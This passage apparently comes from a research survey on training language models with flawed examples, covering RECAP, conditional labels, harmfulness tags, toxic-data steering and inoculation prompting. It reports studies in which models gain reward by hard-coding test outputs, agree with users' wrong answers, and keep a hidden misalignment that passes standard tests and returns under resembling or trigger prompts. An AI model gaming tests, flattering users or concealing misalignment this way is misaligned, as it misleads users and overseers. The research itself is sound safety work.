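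It is also unclear how much RECAP would help stronger models. The models these researchers trained had at most 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with strong safety training, still gave safe answers 98.7% of the time after a harmful opening, down from 100%, so RECAP could hardly improve on its performance.

An independent comparison found smaller gains from RECAP. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained three models on 3,000 prompts of their own and measured safety on WildJailbreak:

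| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

RECAP slightly lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, the best of the three models at reasoning. Peng and colleagues had reported a gain of 10 points for the smaller Qwen3-4B, so reasoning ability can't be the whole explanation. Their results differ from these partly because DAPO did far better on the Llama model here than in their tests, which left less room for RECAP to improve the score.

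Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of openings covers too few of the ways a model goes wrong. In Self-ReSET, a second model monitors the reasoning during training and cuts it off where it first becomes unsafe. The model being trained later restarts from that point, and newer failures continually replace older ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggested the same remedy for self-correction, where models fixed planted errors but missed their own. The lack of newer failures may also explain why the model's own failures did poorly in *DenoiseRL*, which collected them only once, before training. They were the hardest openings at first but soon lost most of their effect.

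The openings don't have to come from a closely related model. Peng and colleagues got almost the same results for Qwen3-4B with openings from a small Llama model as with those from a Qwen model. Flaws that are harder to notice are a more serious problem. When Zhang and colleagues supplied openings whose harm was difficult to detect, the two DeepSeek-distilled models responded safely only 2.0% and 10.5% of the time after RECAP. Self-ReSET raised these rates, but only to 23.5% and 37.0%.

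## Labels that mark an example as bad

A developer can also attach a label that marks a wrong example as bad, then train the model to imitate every token of the example. The label might be a special token, a sentence in the prompt or the name of the website the text came from. The model learns to write bad text after one label and good text after another, and once it is trained, the developer uses only the "good" label.

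### Two kinds of text in one model

Researchers call this conditional training. For a response *y* to a prompt *x* with a label *c*, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, c), \qquad c \in \{\text{good}, \text{bad}\}$$

Without labels, the model has to fit both kinds of text at once:

$$p(y\mid x) = s\,p(y \mid x, \text{good}) + (1-s)\,p(y\mid x,\text{bad})$$

Suppose 60 of 100 training solutions to a problem give the correct answer, 7, and the other 40 give the wrong answer, 8. A model that fits them without labels answers 8 in 40% of cases. With accurate labels, it can learn to answer 7 every time the label is "good", even though it was also trained on the wrong solutions.

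The labels have to be accurate. If the labeller misjudges a tenth of the right solutions and a tenth of the wrong ones, the "good" label covers 54 right solutions and 4 wrong ones, and the model still answers 8 about 7% of the time. A filter based on the same judgements would keep the same 58 solutions, so misjudgements affect both methods equally.

The model also has to use the label, and the fault mustn't leak from one label to the other. A simplified model shows how leakage can arise. Suppose the logit of each answer *v* is the sum of a part that both labels share and a part that belongs to one label:

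$$z_v(c) = a_v + b_v(c)$$

Training the model to imitate the wrong answer 8 under "bad" raises the shared part of its logit and the part specific to "bad" equally, so the logit rises half as much under "good" as under "bad". Training on right solutions under "good" lowers the logit of 8 there again, and with enough training the label-specific parts can account for the whole difference between the labels. If right solutions are scarce or training is short, some of the error stays in the shared part.

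But the method depends on some sharing between the two labels. If nothing carried over from "bad" to "good", the bad examples would have no effect on the finished model, and the developer might as well have filtered them out. The developer wants the model to carry over the grammar, the facts and the sound steps, but not the fault.

### Quality tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled pretraining text to try to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information, and code that breaks Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it depending on the score. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. To generate text, they started with the "good" token.

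The loss covered the label tokens as well as the text, so the model also learned to predict labels. In principle, it could generate the "bad" label halfway through an answer and continue with bad text. The researchers prevented this by setting that token's probability to zero during generation, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments.

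After ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141. Training with labels reduced it to 0.0011. Filtering was the strongest alternative to labels and did better on code style, but for personal information and code it moved the model's output furthest from GPT-3's. The researchers used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability. Unlikelihood training, described in an earlier section, greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on personal information or code style.

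The comparison with filtering is somewhat biased towards labels. The filter kept or removed whole documents, whereas the labels applied to single sentences, so an insult in an otherwise polite article could pass the filter but still get a "bad" label. Korbak and colleagues also found that labelling sentences worked much better than labelling documents, so some of the advantage may come from judging each sentence separately rather than from what the model learned from bad text. They also measured the results with the same scorers that had supplied the labels, so faults that a scorer missed would not show up in the results.

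Labels worked better the earlier they were introduced. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they began halfway, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Labelled pretraining also made the model harder to provoke, but its responses still kept getting worse over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would bring out the fault. Korbak and colleagues mention an early successor to their work, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding such labels to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

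### Labels on failed attempts

Researchers can also label wrong solutions during fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained two Flan-T5 models on correct and incorrect solutions, with a prefix marking each as one or the other. This raised accuracy on three maths benchmarks by 0.5 to 6.2 points over training on correct solutions alone. But the paper didn't test the same mistakes without prefixes, so the gain may not be due to the labels. The wrong solutions also came from PaLM 2 and the correct ones from the datasets' own references, so the prefixes distinguished two writing styles as well.

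Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Learning From Failure*. They had GPT-3.5 attempt grade-school maths problems with a calculator, then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the successful attempts, with or without 10,000 failed ones. In the labelled version, they added a sentence after each problem asking for a correct or an incorrect solution. This sentence served only as a label, since random strings worked just as well. The next section covers instructions that request a fault. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

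| Model and number of successes | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

In the first row, adding failures without labels gave a gain of 7.5 points, and labelling them added another 1.2. Some of the 7.5-point gain may come from more training, because the mixed set was six times the size and every model made two passes through its data. In the last row, the failures did harm without labels but helped slightly with them.

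It is uncertain how much the label contributed. When Wang and colleagues compared different labels, the averages ranged only from 63.2 to 64.0. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" made almost no difference, as expected, because the model learns what a label means from the examples that carry it. But if these runs used the same data as the first row, they were hardly better than the 63.4 from unlabelled failures.

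The count of incorrect tool calls measures leakage more directly. The model trained only on successes made such errors 3.6% of the time. Adding failures to the training data raised this to 10.5% without labels and 7.9% with them, so the labels prevented only about 38% of the increase. Accuracy still improved, apparently because the model learned useful reasoning from the failed attempts.

Labels couldn't make up for the poor quality of failures that came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 55.9 to 52.7 with 2,000 successes, and from 64.2 to 58.0 with 5,000. The labels therefore didn't keep the two kinds of text fully apart, because if they had, the bad failures would have had no effect.

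More precise labels helped somewhat. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the researchers gave different labels to failures whose answers overlapped a lot or a little with the right one. In a test with only 500 successes, the model trained with a single label for all failures did best with 500 failures and less well with 1,000, while the model trained with two labels kept improving. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, also compared labels with other training methods when successes were scarce. Labelled failures gave an average score of 55.9 on maths, compared with 54.9 for unlabelled failures, 51.1 for PPO and 49.6 for DPO. *NAT* still gives no rule for telling in advance which failures are good enough to use.

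Small models can also fail to use a sign of failure in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gave models of up to 1.7 billion parameters a tool call that had just failed. The probability that they would repeat that call when choosing from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, so most of it came from having the failed text available to copy. These models weren't being trained, but conditional training relies on the same ability to treat text differently based on a label.

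### Harmfulness tags and a search that avoids them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also labelled pretraining data, but they trained a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and used the label differently. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and inserted a warning tag in the harmful passages, at random positions making up 5% of their length. Safe passages never contained the tag, so the model learned to give it a higher probability in harmful text, and that probability served as a built-in harm detector.

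The paper's generation method, Safe Beam Search, uses this detector while the model writes. It keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens. For each extended answer, it checks how probable the warning tag is as the next token. It discards the half where the tag is most probable, keeps the most likely of the remaining answers, and repeats.

Right after pretraining, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the standard model and 11% of the time on the one pretrained for safety. Every model then went through ordinary safety training, and nearly all attacks failed afterwards, regardless of the pretraining data. The gap returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before.

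| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context and explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus texts explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting the harmful text and adding refusals and explanations lowered the attack success rate by more percentage points than the tags did, but the tags and the search together stopped more than half of the remaining successful attacks.

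When tags appeared only in fine-tuning, attack success was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be there from the start, which is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' results on timing. But the model with late tags had gone through standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts and refusals. It is therefore fairer to compare the fall from 38.8% to 30% with late tags to the fall from 20% to 8% with early ones. Early tags still helped more, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 30% and 8%.

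### Keeping the content out as well

These methods aim to stop a model from writing the marked text. When the text comes from an unreliable website, a developer may also want the model not to learn its claims. A model trained on "The capital of Australia is Sydney" under a "bad" label might never write that sentence under a "good" label, but still send a visitor to Sydney to see the national parliament.

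In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to discount a source. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. Other training texts linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless tag and "xyz" is the alias. Links with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while links with another tag always contradicted them.

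In a second stage, the model trained on links for new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but not on questions about those aliases. It later answered questions about them more accurately if their links had carried the reliable tag. The loss on the two kinds of link was practically the same, which shows that a model can learn to reproduce two statements equally well but rely on one more than the other when answering questions.

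The effect was small, and the model still absorbed some of what the unreliable source provided. In the first stage, false links made its answers slightly worse than no links, even though relying on them did not help it predict the training answers. The tags also had to be informative, since the gap between them disappeared when each was right half the time. When the tags were 95% accurate, the model relied more on false links with the trusted tag than on true links with the distrusted one. Occasional errors from a good source may therefore do more harm than the same errors from a bad one.

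One possible explanation is that a training step on a link with the reliable tag also moves the model towards the corresponding answers. Before the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradient for a new link matched the gradients for questions about the same person more closely when the link had that tag. They don't know what causes this difference, or why a tag the model had never seen before worked even better than the reliable one when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. In these experiments, which all used artificial data, the effect was stronger in larger models and weaker when each update averaged over more examples.

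Labels can also help a model store useful information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), also in the *Physics of Language Models* series, trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, each shown 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared more than once. With the junk included, the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information per parameter.

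A special token at the start of each useful biography reduced this loss to a factor of 2. With the token, the loss disappeared once the model had trained on the useful biographies 300 times, but without it some loss remained even after 1,000 times. The junk wasn't false, and the model could hardly have memorised people it had encountered at most once, so the token must have helped in some other way, probably by letting the model learn the useful texts without interference from the rest.

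Marking the junk instead would also work, but Allen-Zhu and Li consider this less practical because junk comes from so many websites. They suggest putting the domain name in front of every pretraining document. Nobody would have to rate the sources, since the model could identify which ones are worth learning from. This is convenient for storing facts, but a source can contain many repeated, learnable claims and still be wrong.

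### Toxic text without a label

Maini and colleagues' result for the safest text suggests that a model may need some exposure to harmful material. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added such material without labels and removed its effects later. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic language. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, and the researchers trained each version twice.

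To reduce toxicity afterwards, they used a form of activation steering. It finds directions in the model's internal activations that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations away from toxicity while the model writes. They steered the 30 attention heads (small components of the network) where a simple classifier detected toxicity best. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It also shows the loss on ordinary web text, which is higher for less capable models.

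| 4chan share and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the unsteered model more toxic but much easier to steer. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan data worked better than strong steering of the clean model and did far less damage to general ability. The advantage is less clear on RealToxicityPrompts, where strong steering of the clean model gave slightly lower toxicity than medium steering of the 10% model, at nearly the same loss.

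The proposed explanation is that a model with little toxic training data has no separate direction for toxicity. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a vector of length 1 that represents a feature. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have a dot product of 0.8, for example, moving one unit away from toxicity also moves the model 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement in Olmo itself. They did find that classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the 25% model than in the clean one, and that more heads reached high accuracy.

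A 10% share of toxic data gave the lowest toxicity after steering. Larger shares were worse, though still better than none. The toxic data also helped DPO, which lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. It helped SFT much less, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary with the size of the model and the data, and advise developers to find it by experiment.

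They also tested two earlier methods that label pretraining text with its toxicity. On ToxiGen these scored 19.0 and 22.0, close to strong steering of the clean model, but on RealToxicityPrompts they were barely better than no treatment. The labelling methods don't add toxic text to the data, so there was probably little of it to label. Adding labelled 4chan posts and then steering the model would be a natural next experiment.

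If the later treatment fails or someone removes it, the approach leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean data. Automated attacks succeeded in 38.5% of 200 cases against the strongly steered 10% model and in 46% against the strongly steered clean model, a gap that could be partly chance. Without steering, attacks on both models succeeded at least 80% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to other kinds of wrong example. A model can recognise an insult from its wording, so the wording of a toxic post acts as something like a label. But a model can't tell a false date or a plausible wrong step from a correct one unless it already knows which is correct, so more unlabelled examples of such errors wouldn't necessarily give it a direction to steer away from.

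## Instructions that ask for the flaw

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. The same code does far less harm if the user in each training example asks for insecure code. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported both results in 2025, and other researchers have since turned the second into a training method.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

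In the original dataset, a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant writes code with a security hole. The user didn't ask for the hole, and the assistant doesn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on these examples praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually measure such emergent misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another model judge what share of the answers is misaligned.

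Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, called "educational-insecure", had the same insecure answers, but the user asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so insecure code doesn't cause the problem by itself. Their explanation is that secretly adding a security hole to someone's program suggests malicious intent, while supplying one on request doesn't.

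The size of the effect varies a lot between models. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code left GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned than training on secure code did. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier test in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment. In its own comparison, models that were better aligned at the start worsened more, though they may have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

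The educational control was also less harmless than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and asked the usual eight questions, but wrapped each in text about preparing materials for a class. They also tested models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. For these, they changed the test prompt to request the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training data | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions that resemble the training data |
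|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, educational-insecure | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |

The last four rows show that misalignment can remain after a model passes the standard test. Mixing good examples with the bad ones can make a model pass, but the misalignment reappears when a prompt looks like the bad examples. Later training on good data can also leave some misalignment. After 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned when it was asked for a Python string.

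The first row shows that asking for insecure code didn't make the training entirely safe. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.1, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the class-like prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams published papers on adding such requests deliberately (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Both papers are titled *Inoculation Prompting* because the teams discovered that they were testing the same idea and agreed on a name for it.

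An inoculation prompt is an instruction, added only during training, that asks for the unwanted behaviour shown in the example. For the solution about the rolls, it could be "Make a mistake in the last subtraction." The answer stays the same, and the model still learns to imitate every token of it.

An inoculation prompt resembles the labels in the previous section, but it can't be a random string as a label can, because it relies on what the model has already learned. It also doesn't require sorting the data, since the developer can add the same instruction to every example.

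Tan and colleagues first tested the method on two harmless habits, answering in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They rewrote solutions to grade-school maths problems so that each had both habits, then fine-tuned models on them with different system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered unrelated questions when the test prompt asked only for helpful and concise answers.

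| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in normal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the ordinary instruction, the model mostly learned both habits. Asking for one of them during training left the model with mainly the other, although it had never seen an answer with only one. The separation was less complete when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers, with the share of answers in English capitals falling from 75% to 35%. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also weakened the use of capitals.

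The same team then tried to prevent emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They used three datasets: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded), and answers that express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training without the prompt made the model misaligned on all three datasets, even the last, which contains nothing harmful. Training with the prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases.

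The inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour, however. They still wrote insecure code when asked for programs, and they still expressed odd tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt describes malice rather than the particular habit. A developer who wants secure code would therefore need more than this prompt.

One experiment compared four prompts on the insecure code to test whether any added text would work. The general prompt about malice worked, and so did a specific one that described a coding assistant whose code often has a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the specific prompt, but no mention of errors, failed, as did a meaningless trigger string.

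### Training on nothing but test-gaming code

Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts that described the flaw in the data more exactly, and measured whether the model still learned the useful part of each example. In their main experiment, every training answer was a reward hack. Each programming problem came with one test, and the answer passed it by returning the expected value whatever the input. For example, if the task was to add up a list and the test used 1, 2 and 3, the answer would just return 6.

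Researchers trained Qwen2-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, with four "inoculation prompts" that requested the flaw, such as one asking for code that works only on the given test. They then asked the model for ordinary solutions and checked them against the given test and two hidden ones. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though none of its training examples were correct. The other two prompts still did better than training without such a request and then asking for a general solution at test time. Four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one about lower-case letters, worked much less well.

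The improvement probably came from what the hacks had in common with real solutions. Both are valid Python in the requested format, which a base model often fails to produce. Mixtral already followed instructions, and training with any of the inoculation prompts improved it only slightly over the initial model. This resembles the earlier finding that models can gain from unmarked wrong solutions, except that here the fault the examples shared would have done serious harm if the prompts had not asked for it.

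The team tried three other settings as well:

| Setting and model | Flaw in the training answers | What the prompt asked for or stated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reviews that mention ambiance always get high scores | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher scores | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise for a user who is always right | The user's solution is correct | Most such prompts reduced agreement with wrong solutions |
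| Online debates, Qwen2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic replies | A mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a request for politeness at test time |

In the review experiment, the test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would score badly. Prompts about food or shoe size helped much less than prompts about ambiance. In the second setting, prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers. An inoculation prompt evidently works on the behaviour it describes and not on related behaviours the developer may have had in mind.

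A developer may not know which examples are bad, so the prompts may also be added to good ones. Adding them to data without the flaw didn't significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, but it did make the model trained on harmless debate replies somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Why a request weakens the lesson

One explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answer already likely, so training has little left to change. In the earlier example of a single training step, the logit of the training answer rose by 1 minus its current probability. Suppose a model would write insecure code with probability 0.05 if asked for ordinary code, but 0.90 if asked for insecure code. Training on the same insecure answer would raise its logit by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.10, about a tenth as much, in the second.

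*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the work the prompt does:

$$A(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{request}) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Without the request, training would have to raise the insecure answer's log-probability by 3.00 to make that answer certain. The request alone raises it by 2.89, so training has to raise it by only the remaining 0.11.

The other explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when the prompt is present. The training step may then be as large as it would be without the prompt, but its effect stays tied to the prompt, as with a label. The behaviour therefore seems to disappear when the developer removes the prompt.

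A formula in an appendix by Wichers and colleagues helps to separate the two:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ measure how strongly the model shows a trait without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level before training when the prompt includes the instruction, and $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level that training rewards. *k* is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

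Suppose the model starts at 10 on a scale of 100, and the training answers are at 80. If the prompt raises the model to 70 and *k* is 1, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 20 instead of 80. If the prompt raises it to 90, the training answers are milder than what the model would have written, so training lowers its score from 10 to 0. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project said the real mechanism is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour.

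The second explanation corresponds to a *k* near 0. The model then doesn't learn the unwanted trait, however well or badly the prompt elicits it, but it also doesn't learn anything else it was supposed to.

### Testing the two explanations

Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and measuring eight traits with and without the prompt. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was close to 1, though somewhat lower when the changes were large. This supports the first explanation, at least for mild traits the model could already produce. As a side effect, asking for playful answers during training stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

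If the first explanation is right, the prompts that best elicit a behaviour before training should also be the best at preventing it. The team measured both for many prompts and found correlations of 0.57 for hacking with Mixtral, 0.57 for agreement with wrong answers, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. Elicitation therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in how well prompts prevent the behaviour in the first two cases, and about four fifths in the last. These figures include unrelated prompts, which neither elicit nor prevent the behaviour, so the correlation among relevant prompts could be weaker.

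There were also clear exceptions. A worked example of a hack elicited no hacking from Mixtral but prevented it well. Qwen2-7B, the base model that gave the most striking result, didn't hack in response to any of the prompts before training. Wichers and colleagues think it was ignoring them. Their method for choosing prompts couldn't rank them for this model. But if the prompts had no effect at the start, they can't have made the hacks unsurprising from the first step. The model may have learned early in training that the request and the hacks go together, which is closer to the second explanation. It must still have made some use of the words, because the unrelated instructions worked much less well.

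Tan and colleagues tested whether the effect of a training prompt depends on what the model has already learned to do in response to it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained it further on German answers only. When the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started answering in German when told "You are Bob" too. When the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept answering Bob prompts in Spanish. "You are Alice" gave no such protection when they skipped the first stage, in which the model learned to associate that prompt with German. A similar experiment in which Alice used capital letters gave a weaker result.

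In the most detailed comparison so far, *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on advice from an "evil" assistant, such as how to break down someone's mental resistance. A judging model scored the trained model 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Adding random sentences during training preserved 97% of this score, and adding neutral instructions preserved 95%. Rotating among three prompts that asked for evil answers reduced the score to 31.6. Before any training, these three prompts also lowered the average loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. These results fit the first explanation.

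Other results from the same study fit the second explanation. One fixed prompt instead of three protected the model almost completely, but also stopped it from learning to write in capitals when every training answer was in capitals. If the prompt only made evil unsurprising, it shouldn't have affected whether the model learned to use capitals. Much of the remaining evil also disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt between training and testing, so the behaviour was partly tied to the training context.

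Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, make the strongest case for the second explanation. They repeated seven experiments from the two founding papers and added irrelevant training prompts, such as the fact that honey never spoils. In several experiments, the irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits, occasionally as well as real inoculation prompts did, although nobody could predict which traits. The irrelevant prompts had no such effect in the Spanish-and-capitals test.

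They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings that kept its meaning but left the model no fixed string to rely on. The wanted trait usually came back, at least in part, but in most cases so did the unwanted one. This suggests that much of the protection depended on the fixed wording. This evidence isn't conclusive, since varied wording may also make it harder for the model to link the request to the behaviour.

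Another problem is that some inoculation prompts request exactly what the training answers contain. If a model is trained on bad medical advice with a prompt that requests bad medical advice, it already gives such answers and learns hardly anything, good or bad. The prompt would then appear to prevent emergent misalignment even if it could not separate one trait from another.

Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, used fairly small models, and don't claim that the original results are wrong. They conclude that when the method works well, most of the effect is real inoculation. The evidence so far supports that view. Inoculation can't explain the whole effect, because fixed prompts suppress too many unrelated traits, but meaningless prompts fail too often for the second explanation to be enough by itself.

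*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained to be better aligned. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in all three. Part of the protection remained even when the researchers left the prompt in place at test time, which also counts against the idea that the models had simply learned to misbehave on request. If they had, leaving the prompt in place should have removed the protection entirely.

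### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Other models do misbehave when given the inoculation prompt again, and some do so in response to innocent prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with different system prompts. Telling it to be truthful or "maximally truth-seeking" made it misaligned again. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

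An even odder case came from training on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the 90 examples. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, and in seven of ten runs the rate was 1% or less. But the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included the instruction again, and it was still substantial when the prompt said *never* to adopt an unexpected character. When the prompt said to be funny when roleplaying, some of the trained models were unaffected, while others called themselves Hitler 90% of the time.

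These triggers resemble the inoculation prompt in wording or sentence structure rather than in meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. A developer could use this to look for dangerous prompts before releasing a model. The choice of inoculation prompt also matters. A different one, about answering personal questions as a famous person of the last century might, suppressed the Hitler answers in every run, and only very similar prompts brought them back.

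Small changes in wording can also determine whether the method works. In Wichers and colleagues' maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than prompts mentioning only evil. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of it that loved owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one about hating them, but a prompt about loving birds didn't. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than what the prompt asked for.

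Inoculation also can't supply good behaviour that is absent from the training data. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task about greatest common divisors so that a model couldn't do well by using a shortcut. Inoculated models rarely corrected the user's error. This makes sense because the model has to correct a wrong answer, not just avoid agreeing with it, and the original training examples contained only users who were right.

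The method may also make a model easier to misuse. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked more likely to follow instructions to produce the bad behaviour. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such instructions. In early tests on code and debates, they also saw signs that protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the instruction gradually loses its original meaning for the model.

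### Reward hacking in production training

Inoculation may suit reinforcement learning better than SFT, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers to the prompt. Any hack that earns a reward is therefore one the prompted model was already inclined to write. In SFT, the answers usually come from another source, so the prompt has to match them closely to make them unsurprising to the model.

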